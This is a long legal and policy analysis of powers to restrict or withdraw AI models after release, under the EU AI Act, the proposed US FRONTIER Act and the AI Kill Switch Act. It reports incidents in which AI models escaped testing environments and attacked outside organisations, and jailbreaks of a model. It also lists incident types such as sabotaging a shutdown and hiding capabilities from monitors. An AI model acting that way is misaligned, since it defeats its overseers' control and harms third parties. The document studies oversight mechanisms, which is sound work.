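Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a general-purpose model without a licence. The Act also gives the European Commission a specific power, in force since 2 August 2026, to ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model after release. By early December the Commission had not publicly asked any developer to do so. US officials, by contrast, had to use a power meant for exports to take Fable 5 offline.

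### What a developer must do before release

The Act treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems, the products that companies build on them, such as chatbots and recruitment tools. National authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. The Commission alone enforces the rules on models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), acting through its AI Office.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. They must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's threshold, or of learning that it will, according to the Future of Life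 Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act.

The European Commission says that developers must evaluate advanced models before putting them on the EU market. Developers run these evaluations themselves and do not wait for approval. The AI Office talks to them during the process. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

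Because the model needed no prior approval, the Commission has no earlier decision to reopen, and so avoids the problem that caused the FDA to lose the Menaflex case. The drawback is that nobody has agreed in advance what test result would make a model too dangerous to sell.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

A case may begin with the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts recruited by the European Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A majority of the panel's members must support the alert, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

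The Office can also start a case itself. Companies that build products on a model can complain to it, and national authorities can ask it to act. An independent researcher who finds a jailbreak has no clear right to a decision and would probably have to persuade the panel or a national authority to take up the matter.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model using its own staff or outside experts. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow testers to ask for the source code, the weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the testers asked.

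Finding enough testers may be harder. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit overseeing the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The Commission expects a new EU centre for evaluating models, including their hacking abilities, to start work in 2027.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requesting measures to reduce a risk, it must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, since it would be strange if removing a model took less evidence than adding a filter to it.

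The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting anything. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour.

Suppose testers confirm a model can help novices break into hospital networks. The developer might promise a new filter, monthly tests and a report of every successful attack. Unlike the promises Anthropic made to the Commerce Department in June, these would become part of a formal decision, and breaking them would be a stated reason to reopen the case.

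### What happens if the developer refuses

Article 93 does not expressly require a developer to comply with the Commission's request, as the Future of Life Institute notes, although the Act elsewhere imposes a general duty to cooperate. The main pressure to comply comes from Article 101, which lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure. The fine can be up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

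For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a fine of 3% of annual sales would be more than €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. A start-up with €100 million in sales would face at most €15 million. If it expected to earn more than that from the model, it might pay the fine and keep the model on the market. The Commission could probably fine it again if it kept refusing to remove the model, but the Act sets no daily penalty for models.

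The AI Office has stronger powers over products. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to put the Office in charge of most AI systems that developers build on their own models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

| | The model | The developer's own product built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the measure | A request | A binding order |
| Usual ground | A systemic risk or a breach of the Act | A breach of the Act |
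| Maximum fine for refusing | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Largely the same |
| Daily penalty for delay | None set | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |

Ordering a chatbot off the market would end most consumers' access to the underlying model, but other companies could still build on it. Ordinary chatbots also have few obligations under the Act, so the AI Office might struggle to find a breach.

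In an emergency, the Commission's procedural rules let it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. This power is the closest EU equivalent to Lutnick's letter of 12 June.

A developer could challenge the interim power. The Act required the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, and Article 101 does not mention taking a model off the market before a case opens. EU courts let the Commission fill in the details of a law but not add essential elements to it. Much the same argument succeeded against the FDA in the Menaflex case. The Commission could answer that the Act already allows for urgent measures, because the procedural rights in Article 94 include an exception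 for them.

### Hearings, deadlines and reopened cases

The Commission adopted the final procedural rules on 20 July 2026, and they took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission's enforcement powers had begun eight days earlier.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on checking products. Before imposing a measure, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give the company at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, much as US law requires. A letter without reasons, like the one Anthropic received in June, would not meet the requirement to state grounds.

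A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can generally see the full versions if they promise not to share them with their client.

The rules also let the Commission reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, if the measures do not work, or if there is a "significant change to the systemic risks" of the model. The Commission could probably reopen a case over a newly discovered jailbreak too, because the rules list these reasons only as examples. This would hold even if the developer argued that the jailbreak is not a change because the weakness was there all along.

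### High-risk systems and their certificates

The Act comes closer to requiring approval for some high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Most developers of systems for sensitive areas check their own systems. In this group, only some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent testing organisation that a government has authorised. AI in regulated products needs a certificate more often.

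Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulised products and up to four for the other high-risk systems that need one. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the developer fixes the problem by a set deadline. The notified body must give reasons for its decision, and the developer must be able to appeal.

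A high-risk AI system can meet every requirement and still endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, hospitals might find that tired doctors stop checking the answers of a certified system that reads scans. Under Article 82, a national authority that finds such a risk must require the company to remove it. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

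Under Article 82, regulators thus avoid the arguments about error and fraud that US agencies face. The article also covers more cases than China's Article 21, which requires a violation. Article 93 similarly allows action on general-purpose models over a serious concern about systemic risk, even without a breach.

Articles 44 and 82 will have little practical effect for some time, because the amending law postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems:

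| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

A high-risk system on the market before its new compliance date can generally stay there without certification until the developer significantly changes its design. The amending law did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

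### Legitimate expectations, proportionality and the courts

EU law protects reliance through the principle of legitimate expectations. A company can invoke it if an authority gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, unless a careful business would have foreseen the change. In *Algera* (1957), a case about staff appointments, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority generally cannot revoke a lawful decision that gave someone rights, but can revoke an unlawful one within a reasonable time.

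The developer of a general-purpose model has little to rely on, because nobody made a decision in its favour. Its best argument might come from the code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed. The Commission has said that signatories will benefit from "increased trust" and that it will focus on whether they follow the code, but this does not amount to a promise to leave their models on the market. A developer could better rely on a decision accepting its commitments, but it would know from the start that the Commission could reopen that decision.

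Proportionality is likely to limit the Commission more. A measure must suit its purpose, be the mildest of the equally effective options, and not impose an excessive burden for what it achieves. If a new filter would block a jailbreak, the Commission would have to explain why it wanted the whole model withdrawn.

Two rulings from 2002 suggest how much evidence the courts might require. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, the EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. Scientists disagreed about whether it made human infections harder to treat, and the EU's own expert committee had seen no immediate danger. The court held that officials could act without full proof, though not on a purely hypothetical risk.

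Later that year, in *Artegodan v Commission*, the same court annulled the withdrawal of several slimming drugs. The data on the drugs had not changed, but experts had adopted a stricter view of what counted as effective treatment. The court held that a withdrawal needed new data. The Court of Justice upheld the result on the narrower ground that the Commission had lacked the power to act. Artegodan, which made one of the drugs, later sued unsuccessfully for its losses.

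A working jailbreak or an accident would be new data. If the AI Office only lowered the score at which it considered a model dangerous, without new data, a developer could cite *Artegodan*. The case might not help much, because it was decided under drug legislation and the developer would have no authorisation to defend.

A developer has about two months to challenge a measure in the General Court, the EU's lower court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The courts can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can usually only uphold or annul other decisions.

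The EU courts also hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects, so a developer may be unable to challenge what the Act calls a "request". The developer would argue, probably correctly, that a request backed by a fine of up to 3% of turnover is binding in practice. If the court disagreed, the developer would have to refuse the request and challenge the fine.

### The first inquiries

The Commission first acted within weeks. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that it had sent questions about safety, security and model training to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

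Two accidents had made those questions more pressing. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

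Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

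A formal investigation could take years, and a developer could replace a model several times in that period. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The inquiries may fail because the Act exempts some research. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. Some lawyers argue that both accidents fall outside the law because they happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

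People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the accidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is strongest if the model was already on sale or later went on sale. The exemption covers only work done before a release, and a developer that releases a model with systemic risk must have assessed its dangers properly. If an agent hacked outside companies during testing, that would be good evidence about those dangers.

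The Commission might also point out that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This argument is weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

If a developer never releases the model in the EU, the exemption probably applies, and a power to withdraw would be no use anyway because the model would not be on the market. An agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, so a law that applies only to models on the market might not cover the accident. China's filing rules leave a similar gap.

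### Recalling a model after its weights are public

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Recalling a system can mean disabling it or returning it to the developer. For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall have much the same effect, because the developer can cut off new and existing customers at the same time.

If the weights are public, the developer can take down its own download page and ask other sites to remove their copies. Article 93 covers only developers, so the Commission would need another law to force a site such as Hugging Face to remove the files. The developer could also tell the business customers it knows about to stop using the model. A recall might work reasonably well for a bank or a hospital, but a criminal who had downloaded the weights could ignore it.

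## The FRONTIER Act and rival proposals for stopping a deployed model

In June 2026, US officials used export law to take Fable 5 offline because Congress had never given them a power designed for AI models. Six weeks later, on 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would create such a power. H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

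The FRONTIER Act would not require approval before a model's release. Private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would keep checking the largest developers, and the Secretary of Commerce could order any developer of a frontier model to stop. Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophe and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

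### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill covers general-purpose models whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

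- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Because the harm has to come from one incident, a model that helped thousands of separate fraudsters steal $1 million each would probably not qualify. The bill also excludes risks from information available in much the same form elsewhere, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model.

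The Secretary can issue an emergency order only against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under this definition, the risk has to be present or impending, but the disaster itself can be further off. For example, if a model can help a novice make a nerve agent but nobody has tried, the risk arguably exists today, even if an attack is years away. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, and Congress could avoid the dispute by stating how soon the harm has to be likely.

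### Licensed verifiers

A developer would need a verifier if, over three years, it had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate and whether the developer follows them. The adequacy check answers the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that some state laws accept weak plans.

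"Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill does not explain how to compare the two. If a model speeds up drug research but adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

Verifiers must report at least every six months, and sooner if their conclusions change. If new information, a new capability or a change to the model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to tell Commerce and the developer. The developer then has seven days to send the verifier a plan to fix the problem, and the verifier has another seven to give an opinion on it. If the verifier decides the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

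These deadlines run from the day the verifier reaches its conclusion, not the day it receives the evidence. A verifier could therefore spend two months studying a researcher's report of a jailbreak without missing either deadline. The bill could fix this by also setting a deadline for assessing credible reports.

Outside researchers would have little power to start a review. Members of the public could report "critical safety incidents", such as stolen weights or a model escaping control, but a jailbreak that nobody had yet exploited would not normally count. Commerce must review incident reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public. The patent office has used similar discretion to turn away most challengers.

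#### Losing a verifier's licence

The only approval that can be revoked under the bill is a verifier's licence. Commerce must revoke it if the verifier misled the department, lost its independence or failed to follow its own plan, or if the "evolution of technology" has made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier could therefore lose its licence without having made any mistake. US agencies often struggle to revoke an approval that was sound when they gave it, and the obsolescence clause would spare Commerce that problem.

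The bill does not specify what happens to the models that the verifier cleared with its obsolete methods. Commerce can order a new assessment at any time, and ordering one for each of these models would be sensible.

Another ground for revocation may discourage verifiers from reporting their own mistakes. A verifier loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to carry out its recommendations. Read literally, this rule could punish a verifier that cleared a model, discovered its own mistake a month later and reported it at once. The threat of losing the licence matters because verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. But Congress should protect verifiers that promptly correct themselves, because otherwise they may rarely file the seven-day reports.

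### Emergency orders

The Secretary can issue a provisional order before finishing an investigation. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it takes effect when the developer receives it. Normally, the Secretary must first give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for these steps, the Secretary can skip them, but must explain why in writing and let the developer try to fix the problem promptly afterwards.

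Every order must describe the source of the risk, set a timeline for compliance and state the criteria for lifting the order. If a repair could remove the risk, the order must describe the repair. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's unexplained letter to Anthropic would not have met these requirements.

An order can stop a model completely or restrict particular users, purposes or means of access. For example, the Commerce Department could ban a model from acting on outside networks until the developer installs a specified filter. It could also stop the developer from training the model or using it internally, so an order would cover accidents that may fall outside the EU's AI Act.

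A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue a second one on the same facts. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must replace it with a final order before it lapses and set out the facts and reasons in writing. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

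If Commerce has published relevant testing methods, it must apply them to the model before making the finding needed for a final order. A Secretary could avoid this duty by publishing no methods, so the bill should require Commerce to publish some.

The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the stated criteria or the imminent risk is gone. A developer can apply at any time to have an order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

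#### The hearing

A developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order. Commerce must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. It must give the developer all the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal procurement rules for suspending contractors define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. The standard may therefore be fairly low.

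The bill makes no exception for classified information, though the government would probably want one. It also lets the Secretary, who issued the order, choose the hearing officer.

The deadlines give Commerce a reason to decide quickly. If the developer has asked for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order until Commerce has decided the case, so a late decision could let the provisional order lapse before a final order can replace it.

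#### Copies and successors

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones. It extends to any later model trained in substantial part on the original's weights or answers. This would stop a developer from bringing back a dangerous model under a new name. It could also delay the developer's next model, since companies often use one model's answers to train another.

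The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and works with them to break it. It would not normally bind an unrelated company that had already downloaded the weights, or a foreign rival that had trained its own model on the original's answers. Commerce would need a separate order to bind another frontier developer, and it would have trouble enforcing one abroad.

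Anyone who broke an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. Wilful violators could also face up to ten years in prison, which would probably worry executives more than a fine.

#### Court review and the exclusive route

A developer generally cannot challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary issues a final one. It can then sue in the federal trial court in Washington, which must set a schedule within 10 days and apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. The order stays in force during the case unless the court pauses it. If a provisional order lapses without a final order, the developer never gets this ordinary review.

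The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The exception does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary misused a valid power in order to punish a company for its speech. Anthropic made that argument successfully in California against the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label. Under the bill, a developer might have to wait up to 45 days to make the same argument.

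In return, the bill would make Section 8 the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official issued such an order under another law, developers could ask the court to block it, even before it became final.

This protection depends on why the government acted. An official could say that an export order was meant to protect trade secrets or keep technology from China, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. That would be harder if the government's letter gave no reasons, although public statements, such as David Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon, might help the developer.

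### If the bill had applied on 12 June

If Commerce had served Anthropic with a provisional order on 12 June 2026, these deadlines would have applied:

| Date | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The order took effect |
| 15 June | Commerce had to send Congress a copy by this date |
| 22 June | Anthropic's last day to request a hearing |
| 22 July | Commerce's last day to decide, if Anthropic had asked on 22 June |
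| 27 July | The provisional order lapsed, unless a final order had replaced it |
| 20 October | A final order issued on 22 July lapsed, unless Commerce had renewed it |

The actual suspension lasted 18 days. Under the bill's timetable, a suspension of that length would probably have ended before a hearing decision or any ordinary court review.

Anthropic could have shortened the wait by requesting a hearing on the first day, which would have required a decision by 12 July. It could also have applied immediately for the order to be lifted and received an answer by 26 June, though from the same Secretary. If it had not requested a hearing, Commerce could have issued a final order as early as 23 June, and Anthropic could then have sued, but Commerce could also have waited until late July.

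Under this timetable, Anthropic would therefore have received reasons and evidence long before its case reached a judge. Unlike the New York rules for racehorse trainers at issue in *Barchi*, the FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for the hearing, but a developer could still serve an 18-day suspension before anyone ruled on it.

#### Would the evidence have been enough?

To justify an order under the bill, Commerce would have had to connect the Amazon researchers' jailbreak to a possible incident that seriously harmed more than 50 people or destroyed more than $1 billion in property. Such an incident is possible. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $10 billion in losses worldwide, by a US government estimate, although much of this was lost business, which may not count as property damage. But Commerce would have had to show that the flaws Fable 5 found were in important software, or that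 the jailbroken model could find worse ones.

It would also have to show that Fable 5 gave help that was "not publicly available". Anthropic would answer that weaker models already on sale could write the same exploit code, so Fable 5 did not materially increase the danger.

Commerce could reply that the exclusion for information available elsewhere applies only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model. This suggests that a developer should not escape responsibility just because its competitors' models are equally dangerous. The bill does not settle the question. Anthropic's argument seems stronger against an order to stop a single model, but Commerce's would be stronger if it ordered every developer to fix the same weakness.

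On the public evidence, a final order against Fable 5 would probably have failed. A provisional order might have survived the hearing, because officials had just seen the safeguards fail and did not yet know how far the jailbreak went. The case for a final order would have been much stronger if Commerce had proved Fox Business's report that testers reached all of Mythos's hacking abilities.

Commerce would also have needed separate evidence against Mythos 5. The bill allows restrictions on categories of people, but Commerce would have struggled to explain why only foreigners posed the risk.

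### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) require large AI companies to be able to stop their own systems from running, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts. DHS could also order companies to use these controls, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Others are sabotaging a shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system and losing control of the AI.

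DHS could not act just because tests showed that a model might help with a nerve agent. On the usual reading, it could not have stopped Fable 5 either, since nobody had reported any damage from the jailbreak. Other parts of the definition are much wider. Losing control includes any case where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and the bill requires no minimum harm. An AI agent that deleted some files to finish a task faster might qualify. But the bill requires any order to be proportionate, so DHS could not shut the model down over a few lost files.

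Two days before Lieu introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which helped make the case for the bill. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the hack began inside a test, with an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have covered the hack.

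A company has 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, and DHS has five days to respond. If DHS doesn't respond, the request fails. This reverses the incentive in the FRONTIER Act, where delay can end an order. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit immediately and has 60 days to do so. The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not say when DHS must lift it.

The DHS bill does more for customers than the FRONTIER Act. A company that receives an order must tell users about it, as far as practicable, and explain how it may affect them. When DHS writes the shutdown rules, it must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to publish final orders but has no similar provision for users. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised continuity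 as a concern for businesses. A hospital, for example, would need to know about a shutdown before Commerce published a final order.

### Proposals from AI companies and advocates

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of options that lawmakers can combine, including several limits on a regulator's power to stop a model.

One option is to let the agency act only on a fixed list of violations. It could act if a developer had not published the required safety reports, or if the outside evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Possible remedies include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects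 the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

Another option would require the agency to sue for any of these remedies. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure before suing, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's strictest options |
|---|---|---|---|
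| Reason for stopping a model | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred | A violation on a closed list |
| Who decides first | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, except in emergencies |
| When a court can review it | After a final order | Immediately | Before the order, or soon after a temporary one |
| How long it lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit | A set period, unless a court upholds it |

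Anthropic has an interest in limiting a regulator's power over its products. The closed list would also leave a serious gap. If government testers or outside researchers found a dangerous capability that the developer and its evaluator had missed, the agency might have to persuade one of the two to agree before it could act. On 12 June, the agency would have had to wait for someone to reassess Fable 5. The list would work better if it included results that government testers had reproduced.

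The rule that temporary measures expire unless a court approves them is more persuasive. It would let officials act quickly but would require them, rather than the developer, to go to court. Adding it to the FRONTIER Act would fix much of the problem with provisional orders. A court might need only a week or two to decide whether an order had a plausible basis.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a broader power to a Senate committee. He said he would create an agency to license the most capable AI efforts, and that the agency could "take that license away" and enforce safety standards. Such an agency could act before a catastrophe was imminent, because the developer would have to keep meeting the conditions of its licence. OpenAI sounded warier in June 2026, when the government limited its launch of GPT-5.6.

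The FRONTIER Act would partly address ARI's complaint that the administration holds back models using unspecified criteria, because each order would have to include reasons and the criteria for lifting it. But the Act would not require Commerce to publish provisional orders, so the public might have to wait up to 45 days to learn the reasons.

### Objections to a power to stop models

#### Political misuse

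Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a political appointee, could alone take a company's main product offline for 45 days. The Secretary would have to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that official and could ignore the advice. An order issued just before a product launch or share sale could badly damage a company even if Commerce later let the order lapse.

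Supporters can answer that officials already have a power with fewer limits, as the June order showed. The bill would make them give reasons, send Congress a copy within three days and show the developer their evidence. These are improvements, but they would be more convincing if a court could hear a claim of bad faith immediately. Such a hearing would rarely delay an order based on a reproducible test.

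#### Delay

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue emergency orders without notice or a finished technical assessment, so the concern that a careful procedure might waste time in an emergency applies only weakly to them. It applies more strongly to the Kill Switch Act, which makes DHS wait for an incident, and shutting a system down is of little use against a pathogen that has already escaped.

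If the FRONTIER Act became law in March 2027, Commerce would have until about September to write the rules for licensing verifiers. Developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to start using a verifier, so regular checks might not begin until late 2028. The Secretary's emergency power to stop models has no such delay, so for a year or more the Secretary could use it without the independent evidence that verifiers should provide.

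#### Favouring large companies

Regulation often favors established companies because they can afford lawyers and auditors. The FRONTIER Act reduces this advantage by requiring verifiers only for the largest developers, but any developer of a frontier model could receive an emergency order. Anthropic could offer customers an older model while Fable 5 was offline, but a start-up with a single product might not survive 45 days offline. Commerce should therefore prefer a partial restriction where one would work, though the bill does not require it to choose the mildest effective option.

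The size thresholds could also exclude dangerous models. Commerce can raise the computing threshold by regulation but cannot lower it. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may take fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the bill's emergency power would not cover it. The Kill Switch Act lets DHS revise its definitions every year, taking a system's capabilities into account. Anthropic's framework also suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities.

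#### Harm to innovation

Some companies may hesitate to build on a model that the government can switch off. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued the opposite in a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects developers that can monitor and shut down their systems to win customers in riskier markets. He may be right about a company's own controls, since a bank would want to be able to stop a faulty agent. But if the government could also order a shutdown, the bank would want to know how often to expect such orders and how much warning it would get.

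### Prospects in Congress

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists H.R. 9925 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that H.R. 9917 was in the Homeland Security Committee. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

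After the Hugging Face hack, several members of Congress pushed for faster action. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). That month, ten members from both parties, including Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu, urged House leaders in a letter to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

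*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators were drafting a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

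The biggest dispute may be about state laws rather than the power to stop models. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would also bar states from requiring approval before a frontier model's release on grounds of catastrophic risk. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, Broadband Breakfast reported. Trahan's outline, published on 19 November, would keep state laws that protect people better than the federal rules, but she had not yet released bill text.

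The new Congress should improve the chances that some version of these proposals passes. Democrats will control both houses, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. He wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before January and is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Obernolte will be in the minority, but his support could still help, because any bill would need either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. The FRONTIER Act would give Trump's Commerce Secretary clear legal power to stop a dangerous model, but the Secretary could no longer do so by sending a letter without an explanation.

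## When a power to withdraw justifies earlier approval

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release a model first and rely on the Commerce Secretary to stop it if it proved dangerous. A regulator that can withdraw its approval has more reason to approve early. The strength of that reason depends on what the regulator will learn from the model's use and how much harm a withdrawal can still prevent. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, first in decisions about forests and later in decisions about drugs and mergers.

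### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farming now or decide next year. Clearing it can't be undone. If the government waits, botanists may find out whether the plants have medical uses, and it can still clear the land if they have none. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a planner who ignores this chance to learn will be too quick to develop land. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same result, using the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. The result holds even for a planner who doesn't mind risk.

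Economists call the gain from waiting quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate choice. Delay gains nothing if no new evidence will arrive. It can also do damage, as it does when governments put off cutting greenhouse gases until the science improves.

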